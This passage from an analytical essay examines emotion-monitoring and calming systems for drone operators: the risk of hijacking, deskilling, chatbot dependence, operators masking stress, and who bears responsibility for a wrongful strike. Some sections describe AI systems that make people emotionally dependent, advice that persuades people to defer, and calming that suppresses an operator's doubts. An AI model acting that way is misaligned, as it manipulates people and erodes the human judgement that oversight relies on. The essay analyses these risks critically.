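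A device that can calm an operator can usually agitate her too. The fast beats in BoostMeUp raised anxiety and lowered maths scores, and *Increasing Heart Rate and Anxiety Level with Vibrotactile and Audio Presentation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that fast heartbeat sounds and vibrations can raise both anxiety and heart rate. An adversary who gained control of such a device could make an operator tense when she needed to be calm, or relaxed when she ought to be alarmed. Security checks on the target data and weapon controls would find nothing wrong, because the adversary would not have touched them. The operator might not notice either, since nobody in the blood-pressure experiment suspected the wristband.

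An adversary could also target the sensors. False readings could make a fit operator look impaired, and the system might then take away her controls or lead her commander to ignore her. An adversary who could only see the real readings would still learn which crews were exhausted and what upset them.

Encryption and access controls would help, but the most reliable protection is to limit what the device can do. An attacker would gain little from controlling a screen that can only suggest a slow breath, but much more from controlling the automatic nerve stimulation that Giordano and DiEuliis propose. Engineers could also build in physical limits on the strength and speed of vibrations, record every intervention in a log that the device cannot alter, and ensure that operators can take the device off without losing any function they need for the mission.

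### Would it still work if the operator knew?

Researchers could answer this by varying the beat and the explanation separately. Half the volunteers would feel a false slow heartbeat and half would not. Within each half, some would hear the blood-pressure story, and others would hear that the band can produce a false beat to calm them. The share of the effect that survives is then

reduction in anxiety with disclosure ÷ reduction in anxiety without disclosure.

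In the experiment by Azevedo and colleagues, anxiety rose by 7.9 points with the vibration and 13.9 without it, a difference of 6 points. If the honest explanation halved that difference, researchers would need roughly 1,600 volunteers for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, because people's scores varied so much.

A hospital or air force doesn't need to know how well the deception works, so it could run a smaller trial that compares a heartbeat that volunteers know is false with no heartbeat. About 100 volunteers would be enough to have the same chance of detecting a 6-point reduction, and if the honest version worked that well, there would be little reason to mislead anyone. There is some hope of this, because *Placebos without Deception* (Kaptchuk et al., 2010) found that patients with irritable bowel syndrome improved more when they took pills they knew were placebos than when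 they had no treatment.

What operators hear about a device can also change their behaviour directly. *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, by Villa, Kosch and colleagues, reports an experiment with 30 people in which those who expected a technology to improve their thinking took more risks. Telling the sensor operator that the wristband would improve her thinking could therefore make her take more risks even if it did nothing. Researchers should measure risk-taking as well as anxiety, and compare a single briefing before deployment with a notice each time the device acts. Their studies should run for several weeks, since wearers may stop believing a false beat once they have checked it against their own pulse.

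A test of advice worded to suit an operator's mood has to include wrong recommendations. Researchers could plant errors in some of the software's recommendations and tell half the operators exactly how it adapts its wording. If the informed operators rejected more of the wrong recommendations than the others did, while still accepting the right ones, the wording had been bypassing operators' judgement only because they didn't know about it. If they accepted just as many wrong ones, disclosure would not have protected them, and the developers should return to the plain wording.

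## Do operators come to depend on the system, or learn to hide from it?

Most experiments have lasted a single session or a few weeks, but an operator might work with one of these systems for years. Over that time she could come to rely on it or learn to hide her feelings from it. Researchers have studied both problems mainly in doctors, chatbot users and ordinary employees, so much of the evidence is indirect.

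### Three kinds of dependence

Suppose the sensor operator has worn her wristband for two years, and it has calmed her whenever her pulse rose. If it fails tonight, she may be worse at calming herself than she was before she had it.

An operator might still be able to calm herself but come to rely on the system, rather than her own judgment, to detect when she needs to. If a warning light has always come on when she was under strain, she could take the light being off as proof that she is fit to continue.

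An operator could also become emotionally attached to the system, most likely if it talks, asks how she is and remembers that last week was hard. She might look forward to its company and miss it when the software is down, even if her skills and self-awareness haven't declined. A person can be dependent in one of these ways and not the others, so each needs its own test.

### Taking the system away

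Researchers can test whether operators have lost skill by withdrawing the system. They measure operators' performance before they first use the system, while they use it, and after it is withdrawn. Suppose operators make the right decision in 70 per cent of stressful simulator scenarios at the start, 80 per cent with the wristband, and 65 per cent without it a year later. The wristband helped while they wore it, but their unaided performance fell by 5 percentage points.

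That drop means little without a comparison group that never had the device. If the comparison group improved from 70 to 74 per cent over the same year, just from practice, the operators who wore the wristband ended up 9 points below where they should have been:

(65 − 70) − (74 − 70) = −9.

But if the comparison group also fell to 65, perhaps because everybody had a hard year, the wristband did no harm. Another test some weeks later would show whether a lost skill comes back.

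None of the operator studies above ran this test, and no published trial seems to have run it on a system for managing operators' emotions. The nearest evidence comes from doctors who search the bowel for growths.

### What happened to the endoscopists

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months before it arrived with unaided ones from the three months after.

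Before the AI arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648. The data are compatible with a drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The endoscopists were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study, so the case for deskilling depends heavily on it.

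The study had no comparison group, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the study's first period to 1,382 in its second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that this extra work could explain the lower detection rate. But the endoscopists had also stopped screening, so their total workload may have grown much less than the number of colonoscopies in the study. The change in patients is harder to dismiss, because people from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find.

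Two details in the results also count against a simple loss of skill. When the AI was on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is below the rate before it arrived, so something may have lowered detection on all days, with or without AI. The drop was also much larger among the five female endoscopists, who went from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. The 14 men went from 25.2 to 22.4, which could be chance. There is no obvious reason why AI should deskill women more than men, so a few individuals may account for much of the average drop, and some of them may have had unusually high detection rates in the autumn before the AI arrived.

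Osmani also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed a habit, for example by getting used to waiting for the software's marks and still waiting on days when there were none. In a letter published under the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the longer-term version of this "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to other things. This shift is harmful only if they can't cope when the tool is missing or wrong. Replying to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating.

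Mori also worked on a trial that comes much closer to the withdrawal test, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often each endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

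| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group clearly lost any skill. The inexperienced endoscopists seemed to keep some of their gain, but the apparent benefit disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who had done the colonoscopies. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and they were among those who found the fewest polyps.

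The trial still can't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced endoscopists, the data are compatible with any result between a fall to about 23 per cent and a rise to about 31 per cent. These endoscopists also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The trial had no group that worked without AI throughout.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may wear off. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) made the same kind of comparison as the Polish study, using 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a Japanese centre with AI in half of its rooms. It found no decline in detection in the rooms without AI. The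 endoscopists may have improved with practice over those three years, which could have hidden a small loss.

A large and lasting loss of skill therefore looks unlikely in endoscopists, though they may be less vigilant while they are used to having help. Self-regulation may be even harder to lose, because people practise it in arguments and traffic jams, while endoscopists look for polyps only at work. But an operator has few places to practise staying calm before a strike other than a ground station or a simulator.

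### Skills that outlast the tool

Biofeedback should have the opposite effect, because the operator does the calming and the device only shows her whether it worked. Long use could therefore strengthen the skill. Police trainers who played DUST could still raise their heart-rate variability without the signal, although they were no better at deciding whom to shoot. A false heartbeat or automatic nerve stimulation gives the wearer nothing to practise. A breathing prompt falls in between, because the operator does the breathing but the system picks the moment.

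Software that helps people do a task does not necessarily teach them to do it better. It pointed out polyps to the inexperienced Norwegians for months, and they were not clearly better afterwards. An engineer who wants operators to keep a skill could have them guess their own state before they see the reading, as NASA's trainees did, and then show the reading in fewer and fewer sessions.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that staff practice regularly with the AI switched off, and that managers keep separate records of how well they do with and without it. An air force could similarly schedule simulator shifts without the wristband. This would take some training time but would also produce the data needed for the withdrawal test.

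### Waiting for the alarm

Practice in calming down is little use to an operator who no longer notices she is agitated. Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that suggest how this might happen. Endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was helping to detect polyps, and people who read mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Both experiments involved watching a screen rather than monitoring oneself, but an operator who expects an alarm could easily stop checking her own state.

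How much this matters depends on how good the system is. Suppose the sensor operator, on her own, notices 60 per cent of the occasions when her judgement is impaired. If a system detects 85 per cent, and the two miss different occasions at random, together they will catch

1 − (0.40 × 0.15) = 94 per cent.

If she stops checking herself, the share detected falls to the system's 85 per cent, which is still better than she managed alone. A system that detects only 47 per cent, the share of stressful time that the Fitbit watch picked up in daily life, would catch about 79 per cent together with an attentive operator. An operator who relied on it entirely would catch only 47 per cent and be worse off than if she had ignored it.

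The lack of an alarm is also less reassuring when she already feels unwell. If she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she is impaired, and a system with 85 per cent sensitivity and specificity raises no alarm, the chance is still 15 per cent, so she should tell someone anyway.

Researchers could test for this kind of dependence in a simulator. They would get operators to agree that the alarms might be off in some sessions, then switch them off and tell only half of the operators. If those who thought the alarms were working reported fatigue or distress less often than those who knew they were off, they had been relying on the system to report it for them.

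### Attachment to a supportive assistant

The best evidence on attachment comes from trials of chatbots with members of the public. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

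On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Those who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it than lighter users, even after the researchers allowed for earlier scores.

The trial can't show that heavy use makes people lonely. The researchers randomised the kind of chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may have talked more because of it. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the average changes could be due to the time of year, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. Most people were also hardly dependent on the chatbot, with an average score of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

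Fang and colleagues found that heavy chatbot use was more strongly linked to emotional dependence when people discussed impersonal topics than when they chose their own. They wonder whether such users come to rely on the chatbot for advice and decisions, and lose confidence in their own judgment. If so, a decision-support system that never mentions feelings could have a similar effect on operators.

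Unlike the MIT and OpenAI trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had a comparison group. Some participants chatted daily for three weeks with Replika, an AI companion, while others played word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships among the 183 participants.

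The strongest evidence that design matters comes from a trial that randomised how friendly the AI was. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the internal activity of a language model to make it warmer and more personal, or colder and more formal. Just over 2,000 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Warm versions were at first 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more by the twentieth conversation. Yet people who had talked to a warm version were 6 points sadder when their conversations ended, and keener to seek AI companionship in future. The warm versions did not improve their mental health.

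About 23 per cent of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. The researchers estimated that giving people a warm version instead of a cold one produced one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 if they also used it to talk about their feelings instead of politics.

A supportive assistant for operators would combine these two things, warmth and talk about feelings. But participants found the cold versions just as helpful as the warm ones, so engineers could probably give the assistant a plain manner without making it much less helpful. The participants' work did not depend on the chatbot, and nobody knows whether an operator attached to her assistant would be slower to report its mistakes. That would be worth testing before any ground station introduced such an assistant.

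### Why operators hide

Some operators will instead avoid the system, especially if they could lose their job over a bad reading. Pilots already behave this way with doctors. *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots* (Hoffman et al., 2022) surveyed 3,765 pilots and found that 56 per cent had avoided medical care because they feared losing the medical certificate they need to fly, and 27 per cent had withheld or misrepresented information on a health questionnaire for the same reason. Pilots with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so the true figures could be lower. Even half these rates would be a serious problem, because pilots who avoid doctors also go without treatment.

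In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. He had hidden a mental illness from the airline, and French investigators thought he had probably feared losing his right to fly. The cockpit recorder picked up steady breathing during the descent. A stress alarm might well not have gone off, so the case is weak evidence for emotion monitoring.

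Monitoring can also cause some of the stress it is supposed to detect. Two meta-analyses from 2022, which pooled earlier studies of electronic monitoring at work, linked it to higher stress and found no evidence that it improved performance. Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people and found that monitoring raised stress whatever form it took. Siegel, König and Lazar combined 70 samples and found that monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress and about zero with performance. Most of these studies looked at monitoring of things like calls and keystrokes. A system that tracked feelings could be more stressful, or less so if employees thought it was there to help them.

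A correlation of 0.11 is small, but it could matter for a system with a fixed threshold. It corresponds to a shift of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Suppose engineers set the alarm at a level that 10 per cent of readings exceeded before operators knew they were being monitored. With that shift, about 14 per cent would exceed it, so operators' knowledge of the monitoring would alone increase alarms by over 40 per cent.

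There is less evidence that people mask their feelings from emotion-reading software. For *Emotion AI at Work* (2023), Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers, who saw the technology as a deep invasion of privacy. The researchers concluded that workers may put on the expected emotions to keep their real ones private. Fifteen interviews can show that people have a motive to mask, but not how many would do it or how well. People who often fake their expressions at work tend to be more exhausted, though exhaustion may also lead people to fake. Gross found that hiding a feeling can increase physical arousal.

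How an operator can hide her emotions depends on the sensor. She can hold her face still for a camera and keep her voice flat for a microphone. Sweat is harder to control, but she can loosen the strap of the sensor that measures it. Slow breathing changes her heart-rate variability whether or not she feels better, so training operators to calm themselves this way would also help some of them appear calm to the system when they aren't.

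### If the system were never wrong

Prégent (2026) argues in *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies* that making it impossible to hide emotions, as engineers might hope better sensors will eventually do, would damage social life even if the systems were perfectly accurate.

A smile or a lowered voice can reveal a feeling, but people also use expressions to apologise, reassure and keep the peace. Somebody can apologise sincerely while still irritated, because the apology expresses a commitment to put things right. A worried clinician can still reassure a frightened patient. According to the argument, these acts work only because other people can't see everything a person feels and have to interpret what they do see, which leaves room for doubt and correction. If a screen labelled the apology "irritation", the other person might reject it even though it was sincere.

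Prégent is more worried that institutions would come to treat the readings as the truth about a person's sincerity and worth. A hospital might mark a nurse down for feeling anxious, however well she reassured her patients. More accurate readings would make this worse, because people would have less reason to question them.

Prégent considers the objection that customs would adapt, as they have to other losses of privacy, and replies that any new customs would not serve the same purpose. People often forgive, or promise to be patient, before they feel forgiving or patient, and nobody could make such a commitment if others judged it by what the person felt at the time.

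This reply is too strong. Close friends and married couples are often very good at spotting each other's irritation, yet they still accept each other's apologies because they know each other and can ask what is wrong. The damage seems to come more from giving a reading greater authority than the person it describes, especially in front of someone with power over them, than from the reading's accuracy.

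Prégent accepts that closer scrutiny may be justified in narrow, high-stakes settings that already have their own rules and accountability. Operators often work in such settings, so the argument doesn't rule out monitoring them, but it does suggest leaving some displays of emotion alone. When a mission commander speaks calmly to a frightened crew, the calm voice is part of the job, and a system that reported the commander's racing pulse to everyone could undo its effect. The statement "I am fit to continue" is different because other people rely on it and it ought to be true. A system could reasonably check that statement without treating every gap between a calm voice and a fast pulse as a lie.

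### How hiding spoils the data

Hiding also damages the system, and its developers may not notice. Suppose operators are impaired on 100 of 1,000 shifts. When they are honest, their voices sound strained on 80 of those 100, and they say afterwards that they were struggling. Software that flags strained voices would detect 80 per cent of the impaired shifts, and the operators' reports would confirm it.

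Then a crew member loses her flying duties after a bad reading. On half of the impaired shifts, operators now keep their voices steady and report that they were fine. The developers' records show only the 50 shifts on which people were still honest, and the software detects 40 of them. It still appears to detect 80 per cent, but the true figure is 40 out of 100. If a share *h* of impaired operators hide both their voices and their reports, the measured sensitivity stays at *s* while the real one falls to

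(1 − *h*) × *s*.

If operators hide their stress, retraining the software on their records would make it worse at spotting unfit operators, because it would learn to associate a steady voice with fitness partly from people who were unfit. The most honest crews would also look the most impaired in those records, and a commander who rewarded crews for low stress scores would teach the others to hide their stress.

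Developers can avoid some of this by training the system on outcomes that operators cannot easily disguise, such as the mistakes the tablet logged in the airborne study, although mistakes don't reveal what the operator felt. The more basic remedy is to give operators less reason to hide, for instance by showing readings only to the person wearing the sensor. Some laws already limit what employers may monitor.

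An air force could check whether this had worked by running an anonymous survey alongside the system. If crews admitted to being impaired on 100 shifts in the survey but on only 50 in signed reports, about half of the impaired operators were hiding it, which would give the developers an estimate of *h*.

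## Who is responsible when a machine has managed the operator's emotions?

After a wrongful strike, investigators might find that the operator had hidden her stress, that the system had misread it, or that her commander had seen a warning and done nothing. In *Equipping AI-decision-support-systems with emotional capabilities*, Tretter argues that systems which read emotion will make it harder for people to disagree with the machine, and therefore harder to hold anyone responsible. Experiments support the first step of this argument fairly well, but the later steps have much less evidence.

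### Tretter's argument

A physician who doubts a recommendation from ordinary decision-support software may assume that the software has analysed more data and draws on more recent research, so it is easier to agree. The pressure to agree grows if the physician has to justify going against the advice, because experience or a hunch may not count as a good enough reason. Over time, people may come to approve whatever the software proposes.

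A system that reads emotion gives people another reason not to reject its advice, because anyone who does risks being told that stress made them do it. Tretter therefore expects people to reject advice less often. He argues that the less control people have over a decision, the less others can fairly hold them responsible or liable for it. It is then unclear whether responsibility falls on the developer, the institution, the user, all of them or nobody.

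Tretter would accept these systems only if a broad public debate came first and safeguards for human control were in place from the start.

### Do people defer to the machine?

People often defer to a machine when they are unsure. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed volunteers a rapid series of pictures marked as enemy or civilian, then showed one of them again without its mark. The volunteers identified it as enemy or civilian, heard a robot's opinion, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, 135 people in a laboratory changed their identification 58 per cent of the time, and 423 people online did so 67 per cent of the time. In those disagreements, accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online.

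The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. But the task encouraged deference, because each picture appeared for only 0.65 seconds and they never learned whether their earlier answers were right. People who had first seen civilians were less likely to switch than people who had first seen enemies, so the sensor operator's doubt about a child might be harder to change than these averages suggest.

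The experiment had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether people defer more to machines than to each other. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with 62 US military cadets, who had worked with either a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. Their adviser then recommended the option with the fewest deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. About 48 per cent of each group changed their answers, but with groups of 41 and 21, the data are compatible with a difference of about 25 percentage points in either direction. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers changed them again.

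A machine seems to be more persuasive when it gives reasons. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), Venerina, Koch and colleagues gave 165 people moral dilemmas. A supposed AI that justified its answer in a sentence or two shifted their answers about as much as a unanimous group of actors did. A supposed AI that gave only its answer shifted them less.

These results support Tretter's first step, but they suggest that the problem is persuasive advice, whether it comes from software or a person.

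### Does a stress reading discredit a warning?

Tretter then argues that people will attribute dissent to stress, which separates his argument from general worries about AI advice. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a stress reading makes operators less willing to overrule software, or makes supervisors less willing to believe the operators.

The nearest evidence concerns what people say about a speaker's emotions. In two written studies in *Words Like Weapons* (2023), with 86 and 126 people, readers found a woman's argument less legitimate than a man's when somebody had told the speaker to "calm down" or called them emotional. The effect did not appear in a third study, in which 251 people watched videos. The effect may be weaker when people can see and hear the speaker, or the earlier results may have been due to chance.

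In a civil aviation case that involved no machine, Delta Air Lines pilot Karlene Petitt reported safety problems in 2016, including the airline's handling of pilot fatigue. FLYING's *Delta Air Lines Settles With Pilot Who Raised Safety Concerns* reports that a senior executive referred her to a psychiatrist Delta had hired, whose diagnosis of bipolar disorder automatically barred her from flying. Later examinations found no basis for the diagnosis, and she returned to flying about 18 months after Delta grounded her.

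The U.S. Department of Labor's *Decision and Order Granting Relief* (2020) upheld her complaint. According to AVweb's *Tribunal Rules Delta ‘Retaliated’ Against Pilot For Safety Report*, the judge found that the airline had "weaponized" the assessment and warned against using such assessments to obtain "blind compliance". Delta denied retaliating, and the executive maintained that the questions about her fitness to fly were legitimate.

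Other doctors could examine Petitt and contradict the diagnosis. Nobody could repeat a stress reading taken four minutes before a strike.

A commander should treat a stress reading as a reason to doubt a sensor operator's objection only if stress is more common among operators who object wrongly than among those who object rightly. If 80 per cent of each group are stressed, the reading doesn't help the commander judge who is right. A calm reading could make an objection more convincing, but an operator who has just seen a child in the target area is unlikely to be calm.

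Researchers could test this step by giving crews some wrong recommendations and showing half of the supervisors a randomly chosen stress score for their operator. They would then count how often operators objected and how often supervisors backed them.

### From less control to less blame

Working with an AI makes people feel less responsible. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 Belgian cadets and officers to play drone operators and rate their responsibility for each decision from −100 to 100. The average was 75 when they decided alone and 69 when an AI advised them. It also fell from 73 to 71 when they had 4 seconds to decide instead of 15. But the study found no effect of the AI's advice on how often they attacked, so they felt less responsible without any sign that they had lost control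 over their decisions.

*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) reports a related experiment in which the AI's advice did influence cadets' morally difficult strike decisions, and the cadets again rated their responsibility lower. Yet an indirect measure of their sense of control rose in those decisions. People's ratings of their own responsibility are therefore a poor guide to how much control they had, and an even worse guide to how much blame they deserve.

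Deferring to a machine can be a choice. *Diffused responsibility* describes a clinician who disagrees with an AI's recommendation but follows it because the system has always been right before, and raises the question of whether it would be fair to hold only the clinician accountable for the resulting harm. Suppose the software is right in 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, the clinician is right in 900, and both are wrong in 20. They disagree in 110 cases, and the software is right in 80 of those. Always following the software is a sensible policy, although it harms the patients in the other 30 cases.

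The sensor operator can't rely on an average like this, because she knows about the figure and the software does not. But to speak up, she needs time, somebody who will listen and no fear of punishment. Tretter's last step works best when these conditions are missing. Pressure she could reasonably have resisted reduces her responsibility much less.

People don't always assign blame for an accident according to who had control. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) found that when a person and a machine shared the driving and both made a mistake, people blamed the human more. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge physicians whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged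 physicians less harshly for accepting its advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting its advice did not similarly protect physicians. Fear of blame could therefore push people towards agreeing with the machine, as Tretter suggests.

### Gaps, crumple zones and commanders

A responsibility gap arises when an outcome seems to deserve blame but nobody can fairly be blamed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon commits a war crime, its programmers may not have been able to predict the crime, its commander may not have been able to prevent it, and punishing a machine makes little sense.

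The main objection is that people choose to build and use these machines, so someone is responsible even if the blame is hard to divide. *Instrumental Robots* discusses Sven Nyholm's suggestion that, because people supervise today's AI, we should assign responsibility as we do for joint actions. The objection is strong in the drone case because a human confirms the strike, but several people share responsibility there, and each can blame someone else.

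They can also blame the machine. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's case, in which either a human or an AI pilot bombed surrendering soldiers. Many were willing to hold the AI responsible, and people partly excused the humans involved with it. This would benefit an air force, since no court can punish software.

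The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the controls takes the blame for a failure they could barely influence, and this protects the technology and its makers.

Elish's idea can excuse too much, because the person at the controls is sometimes at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its safety driver had been streaming a television programme on a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention and the company's poor oversight. The idea is therefore a good reason to investigate everyone else involved, but it does not prove that the operator is innocent.

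Many people who want limits on autonomous weapons call for meaningful human control, but they disagree about what it requires. *Command Responsibility* (2021) notes that some countries may take it to mean direct control of everything a weapon does, while others may think it is enough to carry out the commander's intent and keep human judgement over the use of force. Vague wording helps diplomats agree but makes a poor legal duty, so the paper proposes defining meaningful human control as the control a commander needs to command responsibly.

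The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed another test in 2018. A system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person must understand it well enough to answer for what it does. By this standard, a system that calmed the sensor operator until she stopped doubting would weaken human control, even though she still gave the final confirmation, because the decision to strike would no longer depend on what she had seen.

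Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, sets out command responsibility. A military commander can be guilty if their forces commit crimes that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* stresses that the commander is charged with failing to exercise control, not with the subordinate's crime.

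A common objection to applying command responsibility to AI, noted in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, is that commanders may be unable to foresee what a system will do, so it is unclear what they should have known. *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (2024) finds the doctrine sound in theory but seriously problematic in practice, and *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes adapting it. The doctrine also requires an underlying crime, which an honest mistake about a target usually is not, so a commander who carelessly ignored a stress warning could still fall outside it.

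### Four ways the strike could go wrong

Suppose the missile kills a child at the farmhouse. In one version, the screen warned the sensor operator that her stress was high and advised a pause, but she dismissed the warning and confirmed the target. The commander also knew about the warning if the amber light was on. The operator could have paused, and the commander could have extended the deadline. The record would help the developer and the air force most, because it shows that the system warned her.

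An operator who dismisses a warning that she is unfit to continue could easily end up in a moral crumple zone, blamed for an accident she had little control over. If most such warnings are false, operators will routinely dismiss them, so investigators should ask how often other crews had dismissed them without harm, and whether anyone had got into trouble for pausing. She would deserve more blame if she had felt unfit and carried on.

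The log could also count against her if the system had missed real distress. The phone call from home might have left her unable to concentrate while her stress score stayed low, and she might then have confirmed the target without looking properly. Only she knew about the call, and she could have asked for a replacement, but she may not have realised how much it had affected her. The developer knew how often the system missed distress and could have made that clear, and the air force could have had a colleague check on her. Afterwards, the air force could point to the normal reading and say that a fit operator had made a free choice. If she had kept quiet because a crew member had lost flying duties after a bad reading, the air force would share the blame for her silence.

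Responsibility is hardest to settle when the system works as its designers intended. The sensor operator says there may be a child, the system calms her, and she approves the strike. She knew about the possible child and the commander had heard her, so either could have insisted on another look. The developers knew that the system lowered arousal, and they could have designed it to prompt her about her concern before calming her. Yet the record would show a calm operator confirming a target, which would protect the commander and the developers but not her.

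She is still partly responsible, because she confirmed the target despite what she had seen. But she is less responsible if she did not know that the system was calming her, just as she would be if somebody had secretly given her a sedative. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (2025) warns that pilots who supervised armed drones through brain-computer interfaces could lose moral agency in a similar way.

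Nobody can rerun her decision without the calming, but a trial could estimate how much calming usually matters. Suppose operators in a simulator approve 20 per cent of wrongful strikes without calming and 30 per cent with it. Then calming is responsible for at least

(30 − 20) / 30 = one third

of the wrongful approvals by calmed operators. That would justify holding the developers and the air force responsible for part of the harm, even though no one could say which strikes the calming had caused.

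In the last version, the commander had ignored the amber light for an hour. The commander knew about the warning, but the operator may not have. The commander could have asked what was wrong, extended the deadline or brought in a colleague. This time the record would help the operator and the child's family, so the air force would have a motive not to keep it.

Ignoring a single light is not always negligent, since most alarms may be false and replacing an operator has its own risks. But asking her what was wrong would have taken seconds, and she could have mentioned the child. A commander who ignored the light but acted on what she said would have done nothing wrong.

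### Emotion logs as evidence

Aviation has long had to balance the value of cockpit recordings against pilots' privacy, and rules limit how others can use the recordings. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets international standards for accident investigation, bars countries from releasing them for other purposes unless an authority decides that the benefits outweigh the likely harm to investigations. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can publish relevant parts of a transcript but not the audio, and courts can order access only under restrictions. For decades, recorders also kept only the last 30 minutes or two hours of sound, although regulators now require 25 hours on some new aircraft.

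Emotion logs need at least as much protection as voice recordings, because they are more intimate and easier to misread. Investigators can hear what the crew said on a recording, but a stress score is software's interpretation of a signal. They can check the score only if the log includes the raw data, the software version and whatever the operator saw on the screen. The log would also cover every shift, including thousands on which nothing went wrong.

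A warning in the log can look more important after an accident than it was. Suppose a system checks an operator ten times per shift, with a 15 per cent chance of a false alarm each time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the shift is

1 − 0.85¹⁰ = 80 per cent.

The real figure would be lower if false alarms tended to cluster, but a lawyer could still find a warning before many accidents. Investigators should therefore check how often the same warning appeared on uneventful shifts before treating it as evidence that the operator was unfit.

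Keeping the whole log secret would protect operators, but it would also hide warnings that a commander had ignored. An air force could keep two records instead. One would contain the operator's body signals and scores, which safety investigators could read but nobody could use to discipline her. The other would show what messages the system sent, how it changed her work or tried to change her emotions, and how people responded. Courts could see this second record, which would reveal something about her state but much less than the full readings. An outside body should hold copies of both, because the air force would otherwise control the evidence against itself.

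### When the institution knew

Supporters of monitoring can reverse Tretter's argument. Without a monitoring system, an air force can say it did not know that an operator was unfit. Once a system has issued a warning, the air force has a duty to respond, and the record shows whether it did. Monitoring could then shift some responsibility from an exhausted operator to the people who planned her shifts.

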